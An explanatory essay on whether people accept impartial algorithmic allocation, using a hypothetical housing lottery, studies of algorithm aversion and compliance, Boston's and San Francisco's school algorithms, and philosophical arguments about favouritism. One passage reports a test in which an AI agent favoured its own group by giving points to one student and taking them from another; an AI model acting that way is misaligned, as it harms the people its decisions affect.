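An office that switched directly from the officer to the system would have only the figures in the second-last column. It would record the same one-point drop among people who dislike machines and people who dislike losing two flats, although an impartial officer would satisfy only the first group.

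In the fourth row, the calculation is (3.0 − 4.5) − (4.5 − 5.0) = −1.0. Of the full two-point drop, half a point comes from the machine, half a point comes from impartiality, and one point appears only when the two are combined. In the last row, people forgive a human for favouring his own people but find the same favouritism bizarre in a machine, so impartiality raises the AI's rating by half a point.

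The contrast is zero in the first three rows, although impartiality lowers perceived fairness by one point in two of them and not at all in the other. A zero means only that impartiality has the same effect for both kinds of decision maker. A researcher should therefore report both brackets and the difference between them. The first bracket is closest to a legitimacy cost because it excludes general dislike of machines. However, it measures perceived fairness, and people sometimes comply with decisions they think are unfair.

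A study also needs to report results for each group separately. Suppose the contrast is −1.0 in group A and +1.5 in group B. With 60 households in A and 40 in B, the weighted average is zero, so a study that didn't record each person's group would miss both effects.

The test also needs many participants. If ratings vary about as much as they did among the university employees (a standard deviation of around 1.5), detecting a half-point difference between two cells with 80% power takes about 280 people. Detecting a half-point contrast takes about 1,130, all from the group in question.

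Reductionism could still confound the result. A general belief that machines ignore context lowers both AI ratings equally, so it cancels out. But an AI that ignores groups may seem to ignore more of who people are than one that favours A, which at least appears to take account of who has lived in the town for generations. The contrast would then be negative because people dislike being stripped of context, not because they resent equal treatment. Researchers could check this by making the partial AI just as mechanical, for example by having it add a fixed number of points to every A household's score. They could then use Newman and colleagues' questions about context to test whether participants saw the two AI systems as equally reductionist.

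### Which cells existing studies fill

The experiments by Newman, Lavanchy, Choi and their colleagues don't fit cleanly into any cell of the design, because the descriptions didn't specify whether the decision maker favoured a group. Other studies fill some of the cells. The choice experiments by Claudy and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, compared a biased human with an impartial AI, so the two options differed in both impartiality and type of decision maker.

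| Study | Human partial | Human impartial | AI partial | AI impartial | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platow and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | People who allocate between groups |
| Claudy and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | Which one should decide |
| Lima and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | Algorithms that affect other people |
| Myers and Everett | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Advisers in moral dilemmas |

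None of these studies covers all four cells for an allocation between groups. Myers and Everett come closest, but they measured trust in someone's advice, and "partial" in their study meant favouring a mother or a local child. Their result would correspond to the third row of the invented ratings, in which the two dislikes add up. It only weakly supports that pattern in housing, since p = 0.129 is compatible with a modest contrast in either direction.

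Borrowing the human ratings from one study and the AI ratings from another wouldn't work either. The gap between humans and algorithms ranges from 0.11 standard deviations in Newman's university study to about 1.8 in Lavanchy's first experiment, so differences in wording could easily hide the contrast. It is also unclear what people compare an algorithm with. Lima and colleagues found that their participants considered hiring and bail decisions unfair in general, so they may have liked the group-blind algorithm because they had a biased human in mind, but they had no human decision maker to rate.

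A partial AI is realistic enough, though it may sound far-fetched to participants. In one of the tests by Wang and colleagues, an AI agent in Group A chose an option that gave 19 points to a student in its own group and took 14 from a student in Group B. Its stated reason was to support its group. A system trained on the officer's old decisions could produce the eight-two split without any group loyalty. The descriptions should give the human and the AI the same reason for favouring A, since people may judge a loyal officer differently from a badly trained machine.

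Real decisions would make a better test than described ones. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) uses a design that could be adapted. People bargain in groups of three for ten rounds, with some players labelled "Human" and others "AI", although all of them are human. Only the label distinguishes the two kinds of player, so others can't be reacting to a difference in how machines play. The researchers predicted that players labelled as AI would earn less. A similar experiment on allocation could have people divide real money between two groups, either evenly or in favour of one, and vary whether the recipients thought a person or an AI had divided it.

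Such an experiment would also stay useful for longer than a simple comparison of officer and system. If people come to dislike machines less, and this raises both AI ratings by the same amount, the contrast will not change. But the drop from biased officer to impartial system will shrink, and an office that tracked only that drop might think group A had come to accept equal treatment when it had only got used to computers.

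## How perceived unfairness turns into refusal

Most of the evidence so far consists of ratings and hypothetical choices. A household in group A can call the six-four split unfair and still accept a flat, pay its rent and vote for the same council. The housing office has a practical problem only if people act on that opinion, for example by turning down offers or protesting until it brings back the officer.

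### Tyler's account of compliance

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler gave the best-known explanation of how judgements of fairness affect behaviour. He argued that people obey authorities largely because they think they should, not just because they fear punishment. When people deal with a police officer or a judge, they notice whether the official listens, stays neutral, treats them with respect and seems to mean well. If so, they come to see the authority as entitled to decide and feel obliged to obey, even when a decision goes against them and nobody is checking.

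Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering. People who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking these laws less often, even after he adjusted for how likely they thought punishment was. Among people who had dealt with the police or courts between the two interviews, fair treatment did more than a favourable result to sustain that sense of legitimacy.

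The housing system is more neutral than the officer, so on Tyler's account it should win some compliance even from the ninety households that go without a flat. But it draws lots, which gives households no chance to be heard, and they can't tell whether its decisions are well meant.

Critics reply that much of the evidence is correlational. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed it in 2017 and found little proof that fair treatment causes compliance. Someone who already respects the law may both obey it and describe the police as fair. Someone who often breaks the law will also have more unpleasant encounters with the police. In addition, Tyler had to rely on people's own reports of how law-abiding they were.

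Experiments have produced mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, drivers thought better of police who followed a script based on Tyler's ideas during roadside breath tests, but a similar trial in Scotland left drivers less satisfied. In 2022, David Weisburd and colleagues reported a trial in three American cities that trained officers to treat people fairly. Recorded crime fell by 14% in the areas those officers patrolled, relative to comparison areas, but residents there did not rate the police as significantly more legitimate. Behaviour seems to have changed without the earlier change in belief that Tyler would expect, so an office can't assume that a legitimacy survey will predict who complies.

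### Work assigned by a computer

In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) measured both beliefs and behaviour in an experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. They studied warehouse workers who collected products by following pick lists on their devices. Some workers believed that an algorithm assigned their lists, while others received them from a person. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups, so the team called the process only "seemingly" algorithmic, as quoted in UCLA Anderson Review.

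Workers thought the supposed algorithm assigned tasks more fairly. Those who worked with it also picked items 15.56% to 17.86% more efficiently than those with a human dispatcher, according to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*.

Bai attributes the gain to the workers' sense of fairness. The experiment shows that the apparent source of the lists changed both beliefs and output, but it doesn't establish that the change in beliefs caused the change in output. For example, output may have risen because workers spent less time arguing with a machine about their lists. The result does show that a reputation for impartiality can produce a benefit instead of a legitimacy cost. The average doesn't show how a dispatcher's favourites, the workers who correspond to group A, would react to losing the easy lists.

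Other workplace studies have had mixed results. In a field experiment in *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (2021), AI analysis raised employees' productivity by improving the feedback they received, but telling them that the feedback came from AI lowered their productivity. Newman and colleagues found lower commitment among employees judged by an algorithm. Jabagi, Croteau and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Perceived Procedural Fairness of Managerial Algorithms*, surveyed 435 Uber drivers and found that those who thought the company's algorithms were fair were more satisfied with their jobs. This is another correlation, and drivers who earn well have reasons both to call the algorithms fair and to report being satisfied.

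In the experiment in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), 382 people did repeated tasks in Minecraft under a human manager, an AI manager or a combination of the two. The AI gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, yet workers were no less motivated and didn't feel less fairly treated. They seem to have reacted less emotionally to a machine's judgement. People may put up with treatment from an AI that they would resent from a person, so a lack of protest may not be a sign of fairness.

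### Resenting the other player

Unfairness can also damage relations among the people affected. Fleischman (2023), in *Tetris reveals how people respond to an unfair AI algorithm*, describes an experiment by Houston Claure, Malte Jung and colleagues in which pairs of people took turns stacking blocks in a shared game of Tetris. Either a person or an AI decided who took each turn, and the players knew which. Each player got 90%, 50% or 10% of the turns.

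Players who got fewer turns liked their partner less, even though the partner had done nothing except receive more, and this held whether a person or an AI allocated the turns. But players who got more turns saw their partner as less dominant when an AI allocated the turns, and not when a person did. Teams with equal turns also scored lower on average than teams with unequal turns, partly because a strong player who gets most of the turns can raise the team's score.

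A housing office that asks people only what they think of the office could therefore miss some of the resentment. If group A resents the reallocation of the two flats, it may direct some of that resentment at group B's households, who live next door. But disliking someone is very different from refusing to play. The experiment also compared people who got different shares from the start, so it doesn't show what happens when people lose turns they are used to having.

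### Boston's new school hours

Thousands of people in Boston successfully objected to a school schedule that an algorithm had produced. The city's 125 public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that each bus could serve several of them. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) explains that most families preferred a start between 8 and 8:30, but the district couldn't afford enough buses to give everyone that.

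The better start times were also unevenly distributed. Scharfenberg reported in *Computers Can Solve Your Problem. You May Not Like The Answer* that schools in whiter, better-off areas were more likely to start between 8 and 9 a.m. WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) reported that 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8, compared with 31% of Black and 27% of Latino pupils. Most high schools also started early, although research shows that teenagers benefit from sleeping later.

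The district had wanted to fix this for years, but start times and bus routes depend on each other. If one school opens half an hour later, its buses may no longer be free for the next school. INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* reports that changing a single school's hours in 2016 unexpectedly cost over $1 million. In 2017 the district held a competition, and a team from MIT won with an algorithm that could plan all the bus routes in about 30 minutes. The team then extended it to search for start times that served several goals at once, including later starts for high schools, earlier finishes for young children, lower costs and a more equal spread of good hours among racial groups.

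District officials had chosen the goals. The law professor Ellen Goodman notes in The Regulatory Review that they put other goals ahead of minimizing overall change. The resulting plan changed the hours of 105 of the 125 schools.

| | Before | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary students starting after 8 | 27% | Over 94% |
| Elementary students finishing after 4 | 33% | 15% |
| White students in all grades starting between 8 and 9 | 39% | About 54% |
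| White pupils from kindergarten to sixth grade starting before 8 | 10% | 49% |

Before the plan, white students were the only group whose most common school start time was between 8 and 9 a.m. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* reports that about 54% of each major racial and ethnic group would have started then under the plan. By that measure, the planned schedule was close to impartial.

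The School Committee approved the policy unanimously on 6 December 2017, and families saw the new hours the next evening. Seventeen schools, mostly for younger children, would open at least two hours earlier, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times*. A petition against the plan had 4,500 signatures by that Sunday and eventually more than 8,000. Parents carrying signs such as "Families over algorithms" packed a committee meeting, and about 80 people testified. Five city councillors asked for a rethink, and one of them, Michelle Wu, threatened to vote against the schools' budget. Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan on 22 December.

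People then began to reject those in charge as well as the schedule. Chang left about six months later, and observers widely considered the turmoil a factor. A year after the protests, the City Council held a hearing on whether voters should elect the School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints. Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All* reports that a co-founder of the parents' organisation said the committee did not seem accountable to families. The dispute over a bad decision had become a dispute over who was entitled to decide, which is a loss of perceived legitimacy in the full sense.

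### Were parents defending an advantage?

One explanation is that white, better-off families fought to keep the hours that suited them. *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* (Ito, 2018) gives the best-known evidence. Joi Ito, then at MIT's Media Lab, had co-signed a newspaper article criticising the city. The algorithm's designers later showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all the protesters were white, while white families made up about 15% of the school system. The designers had also noticed that most of the critics came from wealthier parts of the city.

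The table partly supports this. Most white children in the lower grades had avoided the earliest school start times, but the plan would have raised the share starting before 8 a.m. by 39 percentage points.

White students would have lost their lead over other groups, but the share of them with a preferred start time would have risen from 39% to about 54%, because teenagers gained so much. Most parents, though, presumably cared about their own children rather than the group's total, and a seven-year-old who has to be at school by 7:15 doesn't benefit when someone else's teenager sleeps later.

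The parents whose complaints appeared in the news don't fit the explanation well either. Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* quotes Jane Miller, who started the petition, and Patrick Banfield, another parent. Their children's schools started at 9:30, outside the preferred slot, and would have moved to 7:15. Miller had chosen her children's school partly for its late start, because their father worked nights and saw them in the morning. She was defending a start time that suited her family, even though most parents didn't envy it.

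The photograph is also weak evidence of motive. Going to a committee meeting on a weekday takes time and childcare, and families with money have more of both. Ito points out that the families who liked the new hours probably paid less attention. The crowd would probably be mostly white even if families of every race disliked the plan equally. A better test would compare how much white and non-white families complained when their schools faced the same shift.

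### Two hours earlier

The second explanation, which doesn't require a racial motive, is that the plan upset the routines of families all over the city at once, after decades of little change. *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* cites the writer and parent Johannah Haney, who found that after-school care for two children from 3:25 to 6 cost more than $700 a month. Banfield's son's school would have finished at 1:55 instead of 4:10. At the same hourly rate, the monthly bill for a family there with two children in care until 6 would have risen from about $500 to $1,100.

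Other districts met similar resistance without using an algorithm. Education Next's *How To Make School Start Later* describes how Saint Paul, Minnesota, repeatedly put off its plan because parents objected to earlier elementary starts. In Kanawha County, West Virginia, parents complained that children were falling asleep in class. Both districts eventually went ahead. So earlier starts for young children provoke anger whether or not an algorithm draws up the timetable.

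In the summer of 2017, Boston used the same MIT team's bus routes to take 50 buses off the road without increasing the average student's walk to the stop or time on board. The district kept those routes after it abandoned the new hours. If parents had mainly objected to a computer planning their children's day, we would expect them to have opposed the routes too. The new hours differed from the routes in how much families had to adjust.

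Every Boston family could look up its school on a list and see exactly what it would lose. In the housing example, reducing group A's share of the ten flats from eight to six lowers each A household's chance of getting one by 3.3 percentage points, but nobody can identify the two households that would have had a flat under the officer. People find it hard to organise around a loss when they can't tell who suffered it. An office that switches to a fair lottery should therefore expect a smaller protest than Boston's, unless someone publishes the totals by group and A's households start to see the missing flats as theirs.

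### What the district had asked

A third explanation is that the process was at fault. The district had consulted through 17 meetings over 18 months and a survey that drew more than 10,000 responses. But parents Banfield spoke to remembered only general questions, such as whether they would favour an earlier start. A parent whose child started at 9:30 might well have said yes with 8:30 in mind. The Boston Education Justice Alliance, a group of parents and students, complained in the Bay State Banner that nobody had asked parents about moving elementary schools earlier so that high schools could start later.

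The plan centred on that trade-off, but few parents knew about it. Scharfenberg writes that the algorithm "made the choices stark", which fuelled the conflict. The district released its analysis of racial equity only after angry parents had begun to fill its meetings, so families first heard the case for fairness as a defence of a decision it had already made. Parents who asked for relief got advice about after-school programmes and changing schools, but had no way to get a single school's hours reconsidered.

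The Henderson School shows how mechanical this could look. It educates disabled and non-disabled children together from kindergarten to twelfth grade. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile students, yet it moved the Henderson's start time from 8:30 to 7:15. Lucy Karp, aged three, had a feeding tube and travelled with a nurse, and her family already needed almost two hours to get her out of the house. Another parent asked whether anyone had considered what kind of school it was. This is the complaint about missing context that Newman and colleagues studied, here made about a schedule that affected a real child.

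A better process might have caught extreme cases such as the Henderson. Goodman notes that the designers could have rerun the program with more weight on stability. Better communication might not have saved the plan as it stood. Ito thinks people would have agreed that the plan was better overall if they had understood its aims, but he doubts that privileged families would have given up good hours voluntarily. Goodman concedes that too many families may have found the change unacceptable, however officials explained it.

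The size of the disruption is probably the main reason so many people objected, because it explains both the anger in districts that used no algorithm and the survival of the bus routes. The process then made it easy to see the schedule as an imposition. Some protesters may have been defending a racial advantage, but the evidence doesn't show that this drove the protest. Unequal resources almost certainly affected who got heard.

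### Equal shares and unequal burdens

In Boston, groups that represented the plan's supposed beneficiaries opposed it. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston branch of the NAACP and two other organisations argued that the changes would fall hardest on families of colour. They said parents of colour were more likely to have low-wage jobs with fixed hours, so they would find it harder to collect a child at 1:55 or pay someone else to. The groups supported later high school starts but saw no research in favour of sending the youngest children to school at 7:15.

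The organisations also disputed the figures. They calculated that more than two-thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils, and almost 80% of Asian ones, would start at unpopular times, before 8 or after 9. This is compatible with the district's claim that 54% of every group would start between 8 and 9, because the district counted students of all ages, and the gains for teenagers hid the losses for younger children. Each side chose the population that suited its case, though the elementary figures describe the families who had to find childcare.

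The underlying disagreement is about what an impartial schedule would equalise. Goodman distinguishes an equal spread of the unpopular hours, an equal spread of disruption, and a spread that accounts for families' different needs. The district measured the first. The civil rights groups wanted the third, arguing that the same early finish is much harder on a parent who works shifts than on one with a salaried office job. The district had acknowledged in its own equity statement that change could be especially hard for low-income families.

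A similar objection could come up in the housing office. Suppose group B's households are more likely to lack a car, and most of the flats are far from a bus stop. Giving B four flats out of ten would take no account of group membership, but B would get homes that are worth less to it. If B's households turned those flats down because the office had equalised the wrong thing, it would be wrong to record their refusals as resentment of impartiality.

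The civil rights groups' opposition therefore doesn't count as a legitimacy cost in Boston either, but it weakens the claim that the protest pitted privilege against fairness. Dropping the plan also hurt the same communities, because it left the old distribution and early starts for most teenagers in place and gave up as much as $15 million a year in savings. The groups seem to have known this. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Re-evaluation of Bell Times*, they welcomed the delay for elementary schools and repeated their support for later high school starts.

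### San Francisco tries again

Two of Boston's designers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, later worked with Zhen Lian on new hours for San Francisco's schools. California had passed a law in 2019 requiring high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8. San Francisco's schools started at up to 18 different times, so complying meant redrawing the whole timetable.

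In Boston, the researchers' program took about 30 minutes to produce a schedule. For San Francisco, they used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which cut this to tens of seconds. According to UVA Darden, district officials could set their own constraints by ticking boxes in a spreadsheet and compare thousands of reasonable schedules. They settled on three start times (7:50, 8:40 and 9:30) and saved about $5.5 million a year on transport. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* calls this the first time an American district had changed its start times with the help of optimisation.

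| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools affected | 105 of 125 | 133 |
| Legal pressure to change | None | State law |
| Time from announcement to first day | About nine months | Less than three months |
| Family routines | Long established | Interrupted by the pandemic |
| Who could explore alternatives | Mainly the researchers | District officials |
| Outcome | Withdrawn 16 days after the vote | Put into effect |

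San Francisco gave families much less warning than Boston had. The district announced the schedules on 25 May 2021 (SFUSD, 2021), and children returned on 16 August. Parents didn't get to use the spreadsheet either, and the district surveyed them about their preferred hours only in spring 2022, after the change. So greater public involvement probably doesn't explain why San Francisco succeeded. Officials knew the alternatives and could blame the state, which may have helped more. Above all, most families had spent a year learning online and had no school run to disrupt.

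INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority of surveyed elementary families and staff approved of the change, and gives the survey's size as nearly 28,000 people. That may be the number the district invited, because *Surprise?* (2023), by the student Shrey Patel, uses 6,304 responses. Average satisfaction was 3.26 out of 5, slightly above neutral, but 2.98 among African American families.

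Parents' satisfaction depended heavily on the result, averaging 4.09 for those who got their first choice, 2.73 for a second choice and 1.84 for a third. The gap between first and third covers more than half the scale, even though every family had been through the same process. Parents with a third choice were clearly unhappy, but the schedule stayed in place. People can be very unhappy with a decision in private and still accept it in the sense that matters to an administrator, particularly when the law rules out a return to the old arrangement.

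San Francisco did not move its hours mainly to shift an advantage from one racial group to others, so the success of that change doesn't show how people respond to impartiality. It does suggest that Boston's plan could have failed for reasons that had little to do with impartiality.

### The school lottery that wasn't

San Francisco had a much worse experience with another algorithm, which its school district began using in 2011 to assign children to schools. The district hoped to reduce racial segregation and widen access to good schools. Until the district replaced it, families ranked as many schools as they liked. If a school had more applicants than places, siblings of current students came first, then children from neighbourhoods with low test scores.

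The system used a version of top trading cycles. Suppose Ana has priority at the school Ben wants, and Ben has priority at the school Ana wants. The algorithm finds this loop and lets them trade, so both get the school they prefer. Longer loops work the same way, and the process repeats with the remaining children and places. Economists have proved that a family can't get a better assignment by lying about its preferences, so parents shouldn't need to be tactical. No official decides who deserves a place, so parents have nobody to charm or bribe.

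Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) interviewed 13 parents for *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, and none felt they clearly understood the school assignment algorithm. Parents called it "the lottery", and many believed it was mostly or entirely random, although it used chance only to break ties. One said it could be "bingo in the background" for all they knew. Parents traded contradictory advice about how many schools to list, and some suspected that families with more time were gaming the system.

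Parents who disliked their assignment also refused it in ways that differed from Boston's protest. They entered further rounds, went to the enrolment office repeatedly, stayed on waiting lists until after term had started, or left for private schools. These options took time or money. A system that removes officials' discretion can still reward the families who push hardest afterwards, which gives everyone else a good reason to distrust it.

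Families seem to have used the system very differently. Among 4,594 applicants for kindergarten in 2017, those eligible for the neighbourhood priority listed 5.5 schools on average and the rest listed 11.6. White applicants listed 16.5. Longer lists may reflect more tactical effort, but they may also reflect worse odds, since 96% of children with the priority got their first choice, compared with 58% of the others.

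Even so, the children with priority ended up at schools where, on average, 45% of third graders met the state's standard in English, compared with 57.2% at other children's schools. A place at a distant school is of little use to a family without a car, and Robertson and colleagues interviewed a mother who could not get her kindergartner with special needs up a steep hill every day. The algorithm followed families' requests, but their circumstances limited which schools they could request. By 2018 many schools were more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them.

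In December 2018 the Board of Education voted to replace the system, citing both increased segregation and widespread dissatisfaction. San Francisco is therefore a poor example of people rejecting a fair process because it was fair. Parents were wrong about the lottery, but they were right that the system was hard to use and favoured people with resources. The board also had independent evidence that the system had missed its main goal. The interviews give only a partial account, because all 12 parents who gave their details had a degree in the household, only one had a low income, and none was Black.

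Later research covered more parents and found that they understood fairness differently. *Algorithmic School Assignment, Neoliberalism, and the Meaning of Fairness*, a 2026 conference paper based on surveys and interviews in San Francisco, reports that their views varied with race, class and where they lived. Some parents were more willing to accept the result because they had ranked the schools themselves. The researchers caution that this acceptance reflects how fair the outcomes seem to parents, not how fair they are. They argue that leaving the decision to technology obscures the link between unequally resourced schools and segregated neighbourhoods, and that satisfying parents' preferences doesn't address this inequality.

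In 2020, the district approved a new policy to start in the 2026–27 school year, according to *Optimization Meets Participation* by Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo. Families will choose among the 10 to 12 schools in their zone, with some places reserved for groups such as homeless children. They will have fewer schools to research and shorter journeys to consider, but their options will once again depend on their address.

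## Whether to design favouritism into the system

If group A won't accept six flats, the housing office could program the system to favour A slightly, preserving a little of the officer's bias in the hope of keeping the peace. Whether that would be right depends partly on what A's households are complaining about.

### What a complaint can be

A complaint may be evidence that the rule missed a real claim. Suppose a household in A looks after a disabled grandfather who lives next to the new flats. The system collected no information about caring, so it gave this household the same chance as everyone else. The office should change the rule for every household that cares for a relative nearby, whether in A or B. The parents at Boston's Henderson School had a complaint of this sort.

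Another household has no special claim, but is so angry that it will campaign to bring back the officer. The office can think the anger unjustified and still plan for it, as an employer plans for a strike it considers unreasonable. The office then has to weigh the harm the complaint could do against other things it cares about, such as B's chance of a home.

A household may also simply want the better odds of getting a flat that it had before. It did nothing to earn those odds, and they reduced B's chances. Its disappointment is real, but it doesn't justify the office taking a flat from someone equally needy.

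Real complaints mix principled reasons with a wish for an unearned advantage, which people rarely admit to. One way to tell them apart is to swap the groups. Someone who thinks carers should come first will usually still think so after learning that most carers are in group B. If someone stops supporting priority for long-term residents after learning that group B's families have lived there longer, they were defending group A's chances. The office can't know people's motives, but it can check its own rules by asking whether it would keep each one if group B gained from it.

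### Wishes about other people's shares

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument for ignoring some of what people want. In a 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books, he compared two rejected law school applicants. The University of Texas had turned Sweatt away because he was black. The University of Washington had turned away DeFunis, who would have been admitted with the same grades and test scores if he had belonged to one of several minority groups. Dworkin wanted to show that someone could condemn Texas without condemning Washington.

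Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what a person gets, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. He used the distinction to answer an argument Texas might have made for segregation, that it satisfied more people than it harmed. A white applicant who wants less competition has a personal preference for segregation, while one who despises black people has an external preference for it. If officials count external preferences, someone's chance of getting what they want depends on how much other people like them. Dworkin called this a form of double counting. For example, when people who never swim vote for a pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer benefits from their own preference and a non-swimmer's.

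Suppose an A household and a B household want the last flat equally. If the office counts only their own preferences, they tie and a coin toss would settle it. But suppose the other 59 A households want the flat to go to the A household, and the other 39 B households want it to go to the B household. If the office counts those wishes too, the A household wins by 60 to 40. A households would win the other nine flats by the same margin, leaving B households with none.

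The philosopher R.M. Hare defended counting every preference, arguing that prejudices strong enough to outweigh the suffering of their victims exist only in fantasy. But Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, points out that a large enough majority can outweigh a minority even if each person's prejudice is mild, as 60 people outweigh 40 in the housing example.

The economist John Harsanyi came to agree with Dworkin in stages. He was a utilitarian who thought that our moral duties to others rest on goodwill. Since goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else, he left sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of social welfare. At first he still counted the extra concern people have for their families and friends, but by 1988, as Chang recounts, he wanted to exclude all external preferences. The change matters for in-group favouritism,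 which seems to consist mainly of generosity to insiders. Suppose an A household bears B no ill will but would love to see its own neighbours housed. Harsanyi would originally have counted that wish, but his later view excludes it.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin called this filtering "laundering preferences". He contrasted it with rights, which usually let every wish into the calculation and then block certain results. Goodin thought that officials disrespect people by weighing a degrading wish about them, even if they later reject the outcome. He also suggested that people could agree to give up meddlesome wishes together. Households in groups A and B would stop trying to steer flats away from each other, and neither group would have to worry about being the less popular one.

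Critics think the filter removes too much. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart objected that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them, by denying them equal respect. Chang accepts that the charge of double counting assumes what it should prove, and Dworkin later said he had meant the phrase only to summarise his argument. His fuller argument is that utilitarians believe everyone's preferences count equally, so they can't stay neutral about a theory on which some people's preferences count for less. This argument applies to a racist ideology, but a household that likes its neighbours needn't have a theory. Chang would still exclude the household's preference, because a preference that discriminates between other people conflicts with the equal concern that makes utilitarianism attractive.

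A reader's letter in The New York Review of Books pointed out that support for welfare programmes and charity also depends on wishes about what other people get. A council that ignored all such wishes might therefore seem to have no reason to house the needy. Dworkin's essay suggests an answer by allowing arguments that rest on an ideal of justice rather than on anyone's preferences. A council can house people because they need homes, even if its taxpayers would rather it didn't.

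Dworkin used the same distinction to defend the Washington programme, which he thought could make society more equal. His argument therefore rules out a group weight whose only support is that A's households want A to do well, but not every group weight.

### The case for giving way

Defenders of special obligations think this leaves out something valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality describes partialists, who hold that some partiality is admirable in itself and doesn't reduce to any impartial principle. Loyalty to one's community is a common example. James Griffin argued that nobody can fully flourish without becoming partial, and that moral norms have to suit the people who must live by them. On this view, an A household that has shared schools, funerals and bad winters with its neighbours isn't prejudiced for wanting them housed first, and an office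 that dismisses the wish as bias is asking people to disregard their ties to one another.

An impartialist can accept most of this when people are giving away what is theirs. Even then, Hooker thinks favouritism has limits. It would be wrong, for example, to give your mother one more minute of happy life if you could give a stranger another decade. The flats are public, but if A's residents' association had built them with its members' savings, A would have a much better case for housing its own members first.

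One argument from loyalty should appeal even to an impartial official. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick observed that people come to expect others to act on their natural affections, and suffer when others don't. An office could use this to justify a gradual change, since A's households may have made plans around the odds they had for years. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on special obligations explains that a duty on this basis lasts only while it does more good than harm, so the argument might support a few years of adjustment but not a permanent advantage.

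Other philosophers start from the idea that a rule can't have authority over people who reject it. Taken literally, this would leave the town with no rule, since B's households reject the officer's split and some of A's reject the system's. In Gerald Gaus's more workable version, a rule has authority only if everyone subject to it has reason, given their own values, to prefer it to having no rule on the matter. Several rules may pass this test, and a society can settle on one of them through its own history and politics. If the flats would stand empty without an agreed rule, both groups might have reason to accept either a six-four split or one slightly better for A. The office could not then insist on the six-four split just because it is impartial.

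The philosopher T.M. Scanlon offers a reply, which is to ask whether anyone could *reasonably* reject a rule, comparing the burdens that each alternative would put on individuals. Suppose the choice is between a fair lottery and a weighted one that gives each A household 1.25 times the chance of a B household. Compared with the weighted lottery, the fair one lowers an A household's chance by about 0.9 percentage points, to the same level as everyone else's. Compared with the fair lottery, the weighted one lowers a B household's chance by about 1.3 points, to below that of its neighbours in A, so B's households have the stronger objection. Scanlon's approach also has much the same effect as Dworkin's filter, because not getting to see A win isn't a burden of the relevant kind.

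Some people will still reject the rule unreasonably. The office could lose the vote even if its argument is right, so it needs to know how much it would give up by making a concession.

### What a weight costs group B

In a weighted lottery, each B household gets one ticket and each A household gets *w* tickets, where *w* can be a fraction. A's expected share of the flats is about:

60*w* / (60*w* + 40)

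| Weight for A (*w*) | Expected flats for A | Expected flats for B | Chance of a flat, A household | Chance of a flat, B household | Flats B loses over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (impartial) | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
| 1.25 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.9% | 8.7% | 5 |
| 1.5 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 11.5% | 7.7% | 9 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 12.5% | 6.3% | 15 |
| 2.67 (the officer) | 8.0 | 2.0 | 13.3% | 5.0% | 20 |

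(The formula ignores the fact that winners leave the draw, which changes the number of flats per round by less than 0.1.)

An office looking for a compromise might cap the weight at 1.25. B would then lose about one flat every two rounds, and each B household's chance would fall by 13%, whereas the officer's favouritism cuts it in half.

The cap might not increase acceptance overall. In the earlier invented figures, moving two flats from A to B lost the acceptance of 12 households in A and gained it from 20 in B. If acceptance changes in proportion to the number of flats, giving half a flat back to A would win over three A households and lose five B households. Total acceptance would fall from 72 to 70, but an office that listened only to A would think the concession had worked.

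The strongest argument for the cap appeals to B's own interests. Suppose there is a probability *q* that an angry majority will scrap the impartial lottery and bring back the officer, but that the capped version would survive. Under the impartial lottery, B can expect:

4(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 4 − 2*q* flats

If *q* is above about 25%, this is less than the 3.5 flats it would get under the cap. Boston dropped its school timetable within weeks of approving it, while San Francisco's lasted despite many unhappy parents, so an office can't assume the risk is either negligible or overwhelming.

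The calculation counts only B's interest in getting homes and ignores what A's households think B deserves. Dworkin would still have objected to it. In the New York Review of Books essay, he imagines Texas defending segregation by arguing that prejudice makes industry more efficient when factories are segregated. Black people would still lose out because of what others think of them, even though the aim of greater wealth sounds neutral. Likewise, the cap helps B only because A's households would otherwise punish B. Giving way may also teach those households that threats work, which could raise *q* the following year.

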